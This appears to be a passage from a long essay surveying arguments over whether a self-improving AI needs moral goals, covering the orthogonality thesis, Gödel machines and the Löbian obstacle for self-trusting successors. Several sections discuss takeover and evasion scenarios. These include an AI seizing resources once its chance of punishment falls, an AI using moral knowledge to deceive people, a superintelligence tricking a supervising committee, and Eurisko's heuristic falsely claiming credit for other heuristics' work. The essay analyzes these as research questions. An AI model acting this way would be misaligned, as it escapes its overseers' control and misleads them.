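Other replies argued from chess programs. A programmer defines winning for a chess program, and the program finds moves that nobody specified, so an AI might discover self-improvement in the same way. A critic answered that a program also needs a method. "Maximize f(x)" does nothing until someone adds a search method, such as trying 1,000 random values of x and keeping the best.

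Another critic, in the thread about why an AI would figure out its goals, pointed out that chess programs play better than any human but show none of the drives Omohundro predicted, and thought that even infinite computing power would not change this. Someone replied that these programs only search future board positions, whereas a general AI with the goal of winning at chess would have more options.

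A narrower claim is easier to defend. An AI that can write and run programs has the option of rewriting itself, and it might do so even if no one had made self-improvement a goal, as long as it expected the change to help enough. A chess program can find surprising moves, but it cannot choose to change its own code, because it searches only through chess moves.

Some participants also thought the agent waiting for continental drift was irrelevant, because nobody would build it on purpose. It behaves like a program that does nothing, whereas people build machines to solve problems and usually care how long the solution takes. One person doubted that even a very patient agent would just wait. If it could plan over unlimited time, it might begin by building defences against meteorites to make sure that it and Africa survived.

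The other side answered that people also build machines to work within limits. Ordinary engineering involves both demands for speed and limits on resources. A demand for speed gives an AI a reason to improve, but a limit on resources can take that reason away. Anyone who makes the reply about speed also concedes part of the original argument, because that reply relies on designers to supply the incentive.

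A limit would have to be part of the AI's goal. If the designers added it as a separate rule, the AI would have a reason to get around it, just as a businessman has a reason to use a tax shelter. But a limited goal is not necessarily a moral one. A machine whose only goal was to make 100 paperclips by Friday, using as little electricity as possible, would be as indifferent to people as one that made paperclips without limit, and it might never have a reason to improve itself.

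Another reply was that most AIs might not improve themselves, but one that did would be enough. If one early AI improved itself and took over the world, it would hardly matter that 999 others had not.

The strength of the reply depends on how similar the AIs are. If each of 1,000 AIs independently had a 0.1% chance of starting to improve itself, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would. If they all came from a few designs with the same limits, they would tend to behave alike, and the chance could be much lower. An AI that did start to improve itself would not have to be friendly, so the reply does not support the moral-goals version.

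The same point weakens the formula in Kruel's 2012 post. He listed five premises: that fast self-improvement is logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible, that it is the default outcome, and that people will develop general AI quickly. He wrote the probability of an intelligence explosion as P(P1 ∧ P2 ∧ P3 ∧ P4 ∧ P5), the chance that all five are true.

One commenter objected that the premises are not independent and replaced the formula with a chain of conditional probabilities. That chain equals Kruel's expression, so the objection fails. Another commenter pointed out that an explosion doesn't need the last two premises, because it could happen without being the default and could happen a thousand years from now. This objection succeeds, so Kruel's formula can give too low a figure.

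### Whether a simple goal can lead to discoveries

Kruel's remaining argument is that the research required for self-improvement depends on "unknown unknowns", discoveries that nobody can set out to make because nobody knows they are there. Benoît Mandelbrot studied fractals before anyone could foresee a practical use for them, and film-makers later used them to generate landscapes. The notes to *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* list similar cases, such as research into how algae move toward light, which led to a technique for controlling brain cells with light.

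Kruel argued that people make these discoveries because they want different things and so explore many routes at once, including some that seem to have little or no value. An AI with simple values would lack the drives to carry out such a wide range of research. It might solve some narrow, well-defined problems, but it would miss the benefits of a culture in which people with many different goals compete and learn from one another.

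In his 2011 post, Kruel compared intelligence to a searchlight. For an intelligence explosion to happen, the light's reach would have to grow more with each gain in intelligence than the distance to the next discovery does. He saw no reason to assume this. He also suggested that the human brain's noisiness might help people make discoveries by letting them get distracted and leave the path that the evidence suggests.

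A commenter on the 2012 post was incredulous, pointing out that simple chess and Go programs often find fascinating moves and that genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate designs, are known for bizarre and creative results. In one famous case, a genetic algorithm produced a circuit that would not work without certain parts, even though they were disconnected from the rest.

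In 2011 Kruel asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from only the rules. A later comment under that post noted that one now had, by playing against itself. Winning at chess is a very simple goal, so a simple goal doesn't rule out inventiveness. But a chess program gets feedback after every game, so its success is weak evidence about the research Kruel had in mind, whose value may not become clear for decades.

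His claim that the most fruitful routes often have low or no expected utility is also doubtful. Suppose there are 1,000 unusual research projects, each of which uses 1 unit of resources and has a 1 in 500 chance of producing a discovery worth 2,000 units. About 998 of them will produce nothing, but the expected return on each is 4 units, so a paperclip machine that knew these odds would pursue them all.

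The machine could not predict what the discoveries would be, but it could estimate from past research how often they occur. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that curiosity can serve another goal in this way. The estimate would be much less reliable for research unlike anything tried before, so Kruel's doubt still applies there, to human funding agencies as well as to the machine.

A machine with one simple final goal could also create variety by running many programs with different instrumental goals and keeping the useful results. It could also draw on human research. When Kruel observed that producing a modern smartphone takes a whole technological civilization, a commenter replied that this civilization already exists. Kruel could answer that programs with their own goals might not keep serving the machine that made them, so the machine would again face the problem of preserving a goal.

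Some limits on discovery don't depend on goals. A commenter on the 2011 post pointed out that an AI improving its own hardware and software would have to solve problems such as laying out circuits and managing memory. Some of these are versions of NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problems get larger. If no such method exists, later improvements might take far more computation than earlier ones.

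The same commenter cautioned that these results describe the hardest cases, and that the cases an AI actually met might be easier. Another participant thought an AI could keep improving by solving the easier problems. In any case, a circuit is equally hard to lay out whether the AI wants to cure diseases or make paperclips.

Kruel's argument about variety also doesn't depend on the goals being good. Researchers who want fame or revenge on a rival add to the variety of research just as kind ones do. His complaint applies to any single system with a stable utility function, so a benevolent AI working alone would have the same problem as one built to make paperclips. If he was right, his argument supports the claim that a self-improving AI needs rich goals, whether or not they are moral.

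It also fits poorly with his argument that a self-improving AI has to preserve its goals, because here he argued that a single system with stable goals would lack the feedback that discovery needs. An AI with one complex, unchanging goal might avoid the conflict if that goal gave it enough different things to investigate. A society of AIs with competing goals would have that variety, but their goals might change as they competed.

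## Whether intelligence already contains morality, 2008 to 2026

The arguments about paperclip machines so far rest on the assumption that an AI judges its plans by the final goal it already has. Some writers instead think a highly intelligent mind would come to see what is right and act on it, as Yudkowsky believed in the late 1990s. If they are correct, a superintelligent paperclip machine is impossible, however carefully its designers specify the goal.

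This is one way to understand the subset claim, that intelligence is part of morality. The claim can mean at least three things:

- The abilities reading: the abilities that make up intelligence are among the abilities that morality requires.
- The agents reading: every highly intelligent agent is a moral agent.
- The norms reading: the norms of good means-end reasoning belong to a wider rationality, which also includes moral norms.

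The abilities reading is plausible because someone who wants to relieve a famine has to predict harvests, plan transport and notice when a plan is failing. But a general who wants to cause a famine needs the same abilities. If the abilities that make an agent intelligent are only part of what makes it moral, then every moral agent is intelligent, but an intelligent agent can lack the rest of what morality requires, which might include concern for others.

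Only the agents reading could support the requirement claim. If that reading is true, an AI that never becomes moral never becomes highly intelligent. But an AI that starts with indifferent goals might either stall, as the moral-goals version predicts, or keep improving and become moral along the way. In the second case, moral goals would be a result of self-improvement and not a condition for it.

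The norms reading supports conclusions about agents only with the further premise that nobody can master one part of rationality without the rest. Without that premise, an AI might follow the norms of means-end reasoning perfectly and ignore the moral ones, just as an accountant can master arithmetic and know no topology, though both are parts of mathematics.

### The orthogonality thesis and the meaning of "intelligence"

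The main argument against the agents reading is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named and defended in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could logically be combined with almost any final goal. An intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like these than one with human-like values.

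The thesis concerns what is possible in principle, so it doesn't imply that every combination of intelligence and goal is equally likely, or that designers who knew how to build a superintelligence could easily give it a goal of their choice. It also allows for exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complex goal.

Bostrom writes about intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers think rationality also rules out certain preferences. In an example he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, although he knows that when Tuesday comes he will suffer as much as on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational.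 Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be superb at prediction and planning, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

He treats moral facts the same way. Perhaps a fully rational agent would understand its moral duties and feel bound by them, but an agent could fall short of full rationality in that respect and still be extremely good at getting what it wants.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) says explicitly that its conclusion depends on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is sophisticated means-end reasoning, nothing guarantees that wisdom and benevolence will come with it. A critic could object that this wins the argument by definition, since anyone can instead define intelligence to include seeing what is worth doing. Under that definition, a machine devoted to making paperclips would not be intelligent, however capable it was.

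Someone who prefers the wide definition can refuse to call the paperclip machine intelligent, but that would not change what the machine can do. It might still improve itself until no human engineer could compete with it. Bostrom chose the narrow definition because it is the most useful for predicting how a system will behave. It is also the relevant one for self-improvement, since finding a bug, designing a faster chip and testing a successor all take prediction and planning.

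Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shows in *General Purpose Intelligence* how much wording affects people's intuitions. He thinks "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence". It sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would carry out the same task. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

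Even under this definition, it might be impossible to become very good at prediction and planning without also acquiring moral goals. Learning about the world might bring moral knowledge, for instance, or dealing with others might teach an AI to cooperate. A definition can't refute these claims, because they are about how minds work.

### Whether moral knowledge would change an AI's goals

The most direct argument for the agents reading starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If such truths exist, a superintelligence would presumably discover them, as it would mathematical truths. If it also acted on them, it would be moral.

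Chalmers presents the issue as a disagreement between the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that reason alone cannot give anyone a goal. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. The LessWrong summary *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”* explains that if Kant was right, people would have less control over a superintelligent machine's values, but a more rational machine would have better values.

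Chalmers leans toward Hume but is not certain. He also points out that the kind of rationality Kant had in mind might not come with intelligence. If it doesn't, an AI could become a far better engineer without becoming any more moral.

Some moral realists answer with the norms reading. They argue that means-end reasoning is one part of general rationality, and that an AI able to take over the world would have to reason well about nearly everything. They think expecting it to fail only on the question of what is worth pursuing is as arbitrary as expecting it to fail only on black holes. The AI would surely know calculus and that there are no married bachelors, which it can't learn just by looking, so they see no reason why it couldn't learn moral truths too.

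Moral errors, unlike errors about black holes or biology, may never lead to a failed prediction or a contradiction. One reply to the realists compares the space of possible beliefs to a spider's web with many tight clusters, each consistent. On this view, reasoning draws a mind toward a nearby cluster, but nothing shows which cluster is true.

A moral realist can argue that reasoning not only removes inconsistencies but sometimes gives people direct insight into new truths. If so, greater intelligence might bring greater moral insight. The two sides then disagree about what reasoning is, and examples of clever paperclip machines won't persuade anyone who thinks such a machine would see its mistake.

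Even an AI that knew the moral truth might not act on it. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could still use moral philosophy, because knowing what people thought was wrong would help it deceive them. In Hume's view, moral knowledge doesn't motivate anyone who has no desire to be moral. That would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves.

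An agent's other desires might be stronger than the motivation from its moral beliefs. If a moral belief pulls it toward helping people with a strength of 5, and its desire for paperclips pulls the other way with a strength of 500, it will make paperclips. An agent might also never acquire motivating moral beliefs, however intelligent it is, perhaps because it lacks some faculty needed to grasp them fully. Or designers might build a mind that pursues its goal without anything that works like a human belief or desire.

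A realist might say that designers can't simply write an overriding desire into a modern AI, because it acquires most of its dispositions through training. People also overcome strong evolved aversions by thinking about them. But someone who overcomes disgust usually does so for the sake of something else they care about, such as fairness. A machine with only one goal would have no such reason to change it. Reflection might change a machine much more if it had picked up many conflicting goals in training.

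The record of intelligent humans gives little support to the idea that more intelligent agents are more moral. Armstrong points out that the ethics of famous scientists have ranged from the humanitarian (Charles Darwin) to the vindictive (Isaac Newton). His examples of evil include Shirō Ishii, who led Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War, and Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber. A stronger link could still appear in a superintelligence, which would be far more intelligent than any of these people, but a defender of the idea would need some reason to expect this when the link is so weak at the levels we can observe.

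Even people who are optimistic about moral progress in AI may not rely on intelligence to produce it. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and revise their values in response. The blogger, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought, thinks today's AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people.

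Yet the essay treats intelligence, philosophical aptitude and alignment as separate conditions to check before any handover. Bentham's Bulldog wants companies and governments to make sure their AIs have virtues and a desire to reflect, and worries that amoral, profit-maximizing AIs could take control of most of the world's resources. These precautions would be unnecessary if every highly intelligent AI were bound to become moral.

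The essay also shows that a moral AI might not be friendly. Its author accepts that the moral truth could be strange and unwelcome to most people, and suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system while reflective AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. So even if the agents reading were true, it would guarantee that a superintelligence had goals that were good for humans only if morality itself required such goals.

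Another condition is that the AIs must not lock in their current values. Like the friendly AI that Yudkowsky described in 2001, they would be meant to revise their goals, so the goal-preservation version of the requirement claim would count against them more than against a paperclip machine.

### Whether it pays to be moral

Another argument for the agents reading appeals to self-interest. Omohundro had warned that AIs without goals to the contrary would pursue resources as human sociopaths do. Mark Waser, another AI researcher, disagreed in 2008 and restated his case in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014). He argues that any intelligence with enough foresight will realize that it can ignore others only for a short time before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches", and he offers humans as proof.

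In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examined three ways intelligence might lead to kindness. An AI might find kindness useful, it might acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They thought none of these was likely to be enough unless people designed the AI carefully.

Their objection to Waser was that an AI might be too powerful for humans to threaten. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Cannon (2010) reports a talk in which Fox made a similar point. Fox used the term "instrumental benevolence" for kindness that depends on other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward. Humans may not be able to monitor, punish or reward a superintelligence.

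Self-interest may keep a weak AI behaving well, but it can do less as self-improvement makes the AI more capable relative to everyone else. Suppose an AI would gain 10 units by seizing a resource but lose 100 if others punished it. If the chance of punishment is 50%, the expected loss is 50, so the AI leaves the resource alone. If the AI gets better at hiding or defending itself and the chance falls to 5%, the expected loss is only 5, so the AI takes the resource.

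Waser replied that many diverse minds work better than one immense mind, so sociability will "*eventually*" become the stronger drive, whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. He may be right about the value of diversity, but an AI that wanted diverse partners could design them itself, and they would not need to be human.

Because so few people share his confidence, he concedes that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He says that humans are kept in check by their moral sense and not by their rationality, which often conflicts with it. He would therefore give an AI moral emotions that it cannot modify and that can overrule its calculations.

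This undermines most of the agents reading. If intelligence were sure to make an AI moral in time to matter, designers would not have to protect its moral emotions from its own reasoning.

Under Waser's plan, morality could hold back self-improvement. He thinks that any single entity with unrivalled power, size or speed does a community more harm than good, so he wants an unbreakable emotional rule that no AI will wish to be without peer. Unlike an AI built only to make paperclips, an AI that followed this rule would have to stop improving, or help others catch up, when it was about to leave everyone else behind.

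### Whether an AI must reason ethically to understand its goal

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen tries to reach a similar conclusion without relying on threats or on a moral truth that motivates by itself. He builds his argument mostly on premises that he thinks Bostrom accepts.

He begins with the difficulty of specifying a goal. "Maximize paperclips" does not specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap at first use, or clips with no paper left to hold. Designers can't answer every such question in advance, so a superintelligence with a complex goal would have to learn what its goal is.

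But it is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal, because learning requires a standard of success. If that standard is a further goal, then the further goal was already the real final goal. If there is no standard, any change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

Petersen answers that coherence can serve as the standard. The machine would adjust its interpretation of the goal, its plans and its beliefs until they fitted together. It could not, for example, both require and forbid clips under 20 nanometres, or insist on using a material it believed did not exist. Coherence gives the machine some guidance, but he thinks it is too formal to count as a goal itself.

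He then argues that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future self. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who, like Parfit's man, is indifferent to what happens to her on future Tuesdays. Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the appointment. Petersen concludes that Hortense is working against herself and that her plans are incoherent.

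Software can copy itself and split, so no sharp line separates its future selves from its descendants. A coherent machine would therefore regard all its successors as continuing the same project. Petersen applies the same reasoning to the machine's past. Human designers aimed the machine at its goal, just as it will aim its successors, so the designers' intentions help determine what the goal is. The machine can work out that people want paperclips for holding paper, and it will make useful ones.

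Even if the designers were malicious, their goals too developed out of other people's, and the machine would find no sharp boundary between the designers' goals and everyone else's. It would end up seeking the most coherent way to combine the goals of all creatures. Petersen thinks this is plausibly ethical reasoning, and that a superintelligence would be exceptionally good at it.

He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical in this way. The figure is low because six premises must all be true, five that he lists and one of his own about the past. If each were 82% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all were true would be 0.82⁶, or about 30%.

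The extension to the past is the weakest step. A paperclip machine has a reason to make its successors share its goal, because they will then make paperclips. It has no similar reason to serve its predecessors, whose wishes may conflict with that goal.

A commenter on the LessWrong summary of Chalmers had proposed a similar idea. An AI unsure what its creator meant by giving paperclips infinite value might trace the instruction back to a wish for profit, and then to the values of humanity as a whole. The commenter suggested that well-designed AIs would converge on a universal morality in this way, but called the hypothesis improbable and limited it to AIs that are good at philosophical reflection.

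Another participant answered that an agent has no automatic reason to care about what the agents in its causal history cared about, any more than about what they hated. Humans, for example, can know that evolution shaped them to have many descendants without making that their aim.

Petersen's step would work if the designers had built the machine to treat their intentions as evidence about its goal, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2001. But the machine would then be ethical because its designers chose to build it that way, not because it was intelligent.

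Coherence may not be enough either. Petersen discusses Christine Korsgaard, who defends the Kantian idea that being a coherent agent is enough to make someone ethical. Allan Gibbard objected that a Caligula who consistently tries to maximize suffering could be thoroughly coherent. Petersen agrees that this is possible, so he adds his claims about predecessors and successors. Even indifference to future Tuesdays can be coherent. Street imagines a being whose psychology changes every seven days, so that on Tuesdays he still feels pain but does not mind it, and therefore, unlike Hortense, he is not in conflict with his future self.

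The argument also doesn't apply to simple goals. If a programmer could define a paperclip exactly by its alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing left to interpret. Petersen suspects that a goal this simple might not be able to support a superintelligence, because the wide range of means available to such a mind might make the goal complex too. But he isn't sure, and says that if he is wrong "we would still be in serious trouble".

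That suspicion is close to the rich-goals version of the requirement claim, since it makes complexity the condition for intelligence. The rest of the argument gives no reason to think an AI without moral goals would stop improving. In Petersen's account, the machine becomes ethical because it already reasons well enough to work out what its goal means.

### Whether people could build a superintelligence with any goal

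Armstrong tries to show how someone could build a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal, without addressing the philosophy of morality. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they would cripple it, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down.

Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives. AIXI can't exist, because no computer could carry out the calculations it requires. But he imagines a similar agent with unlimited resources that tries to design a real-world AI with the same goal. Someone who thinks that no intelligent AI could have that goal must believe that even this designer would fail, and that a human society would fail after a million years of well-funded effort.

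He also combines simple parts into agents with unusual goals. A person with a gun to their head will carry out nearly any task without becoming less intelligent. A designer could put the gunman and the victim in one program, which would then work toward the gunman's goal. The gunman needs only enough intelligence to check whether the program is achieving that goal, and the victim needs to care about something the gunman controls, such as the victim's own survival.

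Armstrong's best construction for superintelligence pairs an "Oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, with a human-level AI that has the goal G. The human-level AI lists its possible actions, asks the Oracle what each would lead to, and chooses the one that best achieves G. Together, they form a superintelligence with the goal G. Armstrong concludes that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis must also believe that nobody can build an Oracle.

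A defender of the agents reading could accept that conclusion and argue that an Oracle, being superintelligent, would also be moral and might refuse to help turn people into paperclips. But then the Oracle would have to withhold even ordinary facts whenever they might help a bad cause, and engineers would have to be unable to build the same predictive ability without the morals. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, because every superintelligence needs to predict the consequences of actions, whatever its goal.

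He makes weaker claims for some of his other devices. For example, he says a committee of human-level AIs could supervise a superintelligence and keep it working on G only if it was not clever enough to trick them. He also claims only to have made the thesis more likely for AIs that people could really build, not to have proved it.

His reply to the idea that self-improving AIs would all converge on a few goals bears on the claim that such an AI needs moral goals. An AI with the goal G would try to keep G while improving its own intelligence. If it suspected that more intelligent minds tend to become moral, it would take precautions against that. The convergence idea is true only if nearly all such AIs would converge despite their own best efforts and those of their designers.

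Such efforts may well fail, but Armstrong asks why failure should lead to a small set of goals rather than a much wider range. Accidents and faulty designs could change an AI's goal from making paperclips to making staples, or to something nobody has thought of. Value drift is therefore a poor argument for the agents reading, because an AI whose values drift has no particular tendency to move toward morality.

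Armstrong's constructions show which agents could exist. He says he does not try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely over time, and recursive self-improvement happens over time. It may be that a superintelligence that wants only to count sand could exist but could not realistically be developed from the AIs that people build.

In 2012 Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis misguided because it concerns only what is possible in principle. He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in the actual world, the probability that a mind has a given goal varies with its level of intelligence. He thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would have a really stupid goal.

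A LessWrong reader tried to reconstruct his reasons. Human brains evolved to compete for food, status and mates, yet some of the most intelligent people have devoted themselves to painting, mathematics or life as a hermit. Abstract ideas seem to have taken over learning systems that evolved for other purposes, and perhaps they would do the same in any AI that learned the way a brain does.

Another reader objected that this had happened only once. The first reader joked that Laplace's rule of succession gives a two-thirds chance that it will happen again. After s successes in n trials, the rule estimates the chance of another success as (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 for one success in one trial. But the rule gives 1/2 before any trials, so the one observed case raises the estimate by only 1/6. The human case also doesn't show that abstract ideas favour morality, since a mind can be absorbed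 in pure mathematics and indifferent to people.

The Interdependency Thesis could still be true. Armstrong himself expects that the first teams to build advanced AI will aim for a narrow range of goals, and an AI that learns from human culture may pick up human ideas about which goals are stupid. In both cases, the AI's goals depend on its makers and its training, and different makers could produce a different correlation between intelligence and goals.

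### Bostrom's exception for minds that modify themselves

In 2012 Bostrom listed some "weak constraints" on the orthogonality thesis. The one that matters most for self-improvement is that an intelligent mind may soon cease to be intelligent if it can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (Cannon, 2014) notes that Bostrom kept this example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* but no longer called the constraints weak. Bostrom still thought that they should not obscure the basic independence of intelligence and goals.

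Armstrong writes more bluntly that the thesis "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be much less efficient might begin at any level of intelligence but would not stay there, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. The same is true of an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient.

The exception means that a final goal can limit how intelligent a self-modifying mind becomes, which is the general idea behind the requirement claim. That claim is about which goals allow a mind to keep or increase its intelligence over many rounds of changes, so pointing out that any goal can go with any level of intelligence at a given moment isn't enough to answer it.

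The exception excludes goals because of what they imply about intelligence, not because they are immoral. An AI that wanted to be stupid out of kindness, so that it could never endanger anyone, would fall under the exception, but a torturer that wanted to become ever more inventive would not. The exception therefore supports the incentive version of the requirement claim but neither strengthens nor weakens the moral-goals version.

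Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat described in 1983, provides a small real example. It could create and change its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. Waser recounts that it once produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that Eurisko should delete them. By luck, this heuristic was among the first it deleted, and the problem disappeared.

Another heuristic reached a rating of 999, nearly the highest possible, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Because Eurisko's rules could access all its code, Lenat could not rely on ordinary safeguards, and he finally had to put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it. Self-modification eliminated the heuristic that called for deletions, which deleted itself, but not the dishonest one, which kept taking credit for other heuristics'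 work until Lenat intervened.

A defender of the moral-goals version could try to widen the exception by arguing that harmful or indifferent goals are also unstable in a mind that modifies itself. Goertzel suggested in 2002 that value systems with a certain structure, which he called a "dual network", are more likely than others to survive repeated changes meant to increase intelligence. If only moral value systems had this structure, that would support the moral-goals version.

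The defender would have to explain what makes the other goals unstable. An agent that wants to be stupid will act to make itself less intelligent, but an agent that wants paperclips usually has a reason to become more intelligent. The remaining possibility is that a self-modifying program cannot reliably carry its goal from one version to the next, which is partly a mathematical question.

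## Mathematical models of agents that rewrite themselves, 2003 to 2025

Omohundro argued informally that a self-improving agent will usually protect its goal. Other researchers have built mathematical models of such agents that specify what the agent is and when it accepts a change to itself. With a model, anyone can test whether a result depends on the agent's goal by checking whether the proof still holds for a different one.

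### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced it in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal systems can contain statements about themselves.

The machine begins with two programs that run side by side. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the costs and rewards of actions, and the machine's own initial code. The axioms also include a utility function u, such as the total reward the machine can expect for the rest of its life:

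u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at the present time t, and T is the end of the machine's life.

The proof searcher generates possible new programs. For each one, it tries to prove that u is higher if the machine runs the new program now than if it keeps its present code and goes on searching. As soon as it finds such a proof, the machine runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

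The comparison with further search keeps the machine from accepting a small gain too early. The value of searching further accounts for every better program the searcher might find later, so if a much better one were likely to turn up soon, the machine could not prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in this sense, provided that its axioms are consistent.

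His proof works for any utility function that can be written formally. His examples include finding a short route through a network, settling Goldbach's conjecture about even numbers as quickly as possible, and keeping a robot supplied with petrol. The proof would also cover making paperclips or relieving pain. The machine can replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the present one.

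The goal can still affect how far a particular machine improves. Schmidhuber mentions a task that rewards the machine for repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and stay "dumb". If it had a hard problem and 100 years to live, it might instead spend 10 years building faster computers. This supports the incentive version of the requirement claim, but it doesn't show that the goal must be moral, since the simple action could be pressing a lever that feeds a hungry child or one that makes a paperclip.

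A Gödel machine is limited in what it can prove, whatever its goal. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber accepts that in some specially constructed cases the machine will never find a rewrite.

The search may also take far too long, because each method of proof gets a share of the search time that shrinks with the method's length. If there are only two possible instructions, a method 100 instructions long gets 1 part in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. The machine could speed up its search, but only after finding a proof that a faster method helps.

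The theorem therefore guarantees that any rewrite the machine makes will be a good one, but it does not guarantee that the machine will make any. A rewrite that replaces the proof searcher may be especially hard to justify, because the machine must prove something about conclusions that the new searcher has not yet reached.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this difficulty in a simpler model. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The LessWrong post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced their paper as the second in a series on open problems in friendly AI.

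Their basic agent has a goal, G, and a formal theory, T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. It takes an action b only if it can prove in T that b leads to G. Suppose it considers building a faster successor with the same goal, theory and rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a successor is useful mainly for thinking of actions the original hasn't thought of. Instead, it has to reason in general terms that the successor will do b only if T proves that b leads to G, that whatever T proves is true, and that whatever the successor does will therefore lead to G.

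The problem is the step "whatever T proves is true", which T can almost never prove. Let □P stand for "T proves P". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. So T can prove that its own proof of P would be reliable only if it can prove P anyway.

The derivation uses three standard facts about provability:

- If T proves P, then T proves □P.
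- T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- T proves that if □P, then □□P.

It also uses a sentence, L, that refers to itself. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct L so that T proves L ↔ (□L → P). Roughly, L means "if T proves this sentence, then P". The derivation then goes as follows:

1. By the construction of L, T proves L → (□L → P).
2. T can prove that it proves this, so T proves □(L → (□L → P)).
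3. Distributing □ over the arrows gives □L → (□□L → □P).
4. T also proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □P.
5. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Together with step 4, this gives □L → P.
6. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. T therefore proves □L, and by step 5 it proves P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T is consistent. A theory that could prove its own consistency could therefore also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

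For the agent, P is the statement that a particular action leads to G. The agent needs to prove □P → P for every action its successor might take, but it can do this only for actions that it has already proved lead to G. So it could approve the successor only after doing all of the successor's reasoning itself.

Even if the agent proves that its successor will act only on proofs in T and will build only agents with the same restriction, it has shown only that the successor will have a proof. The agent must still infer from the existence of that proof that the proved statement is true.

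Starting with a stronger theory postpones the problem. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T, but that successor can only approve one that reasons in a still weaker theory. To allow for ten rewrites, an agent has to start with T₁₀, which includes the assumption that whatever T₉ proves is true, and so on down to T. Each new version may run faster than the last, but it can prove less, and eventually it can't prove enough to justify a successor.

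Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It arises for any G that T can express, because the derivation assumes nothing else about G.

### Ways round the obstacle

The mathematician Benja Fallenstein proposed one solution, called parametric polymorphism. It adds a symbol, κ, for a whole number whose value the agent never learns. For any statement φ about κ, the agent may assume that if its theory proves φ(κ) and κ is greater than 0, then φ(κ − 1) is true. The agent therefore trusts a slightly weakened version of each conclusion its successor reaches. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the statement the successor proves differs from the one the agent accepts.

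The assumption is safe for every whole number κ. It has no effect when κ is 0, and if the theory is reliable when κ is n, the assumption is also true when κ is n + 1.

The agent and its successor can use the same theory, so they do not use up a supply of stronger theories. In *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a LessWrong participant suggests that the series of agents must still end when a later agent discovers that κ is too small. The reply is that these agents never discover anything about κ, so they can always build a successor.

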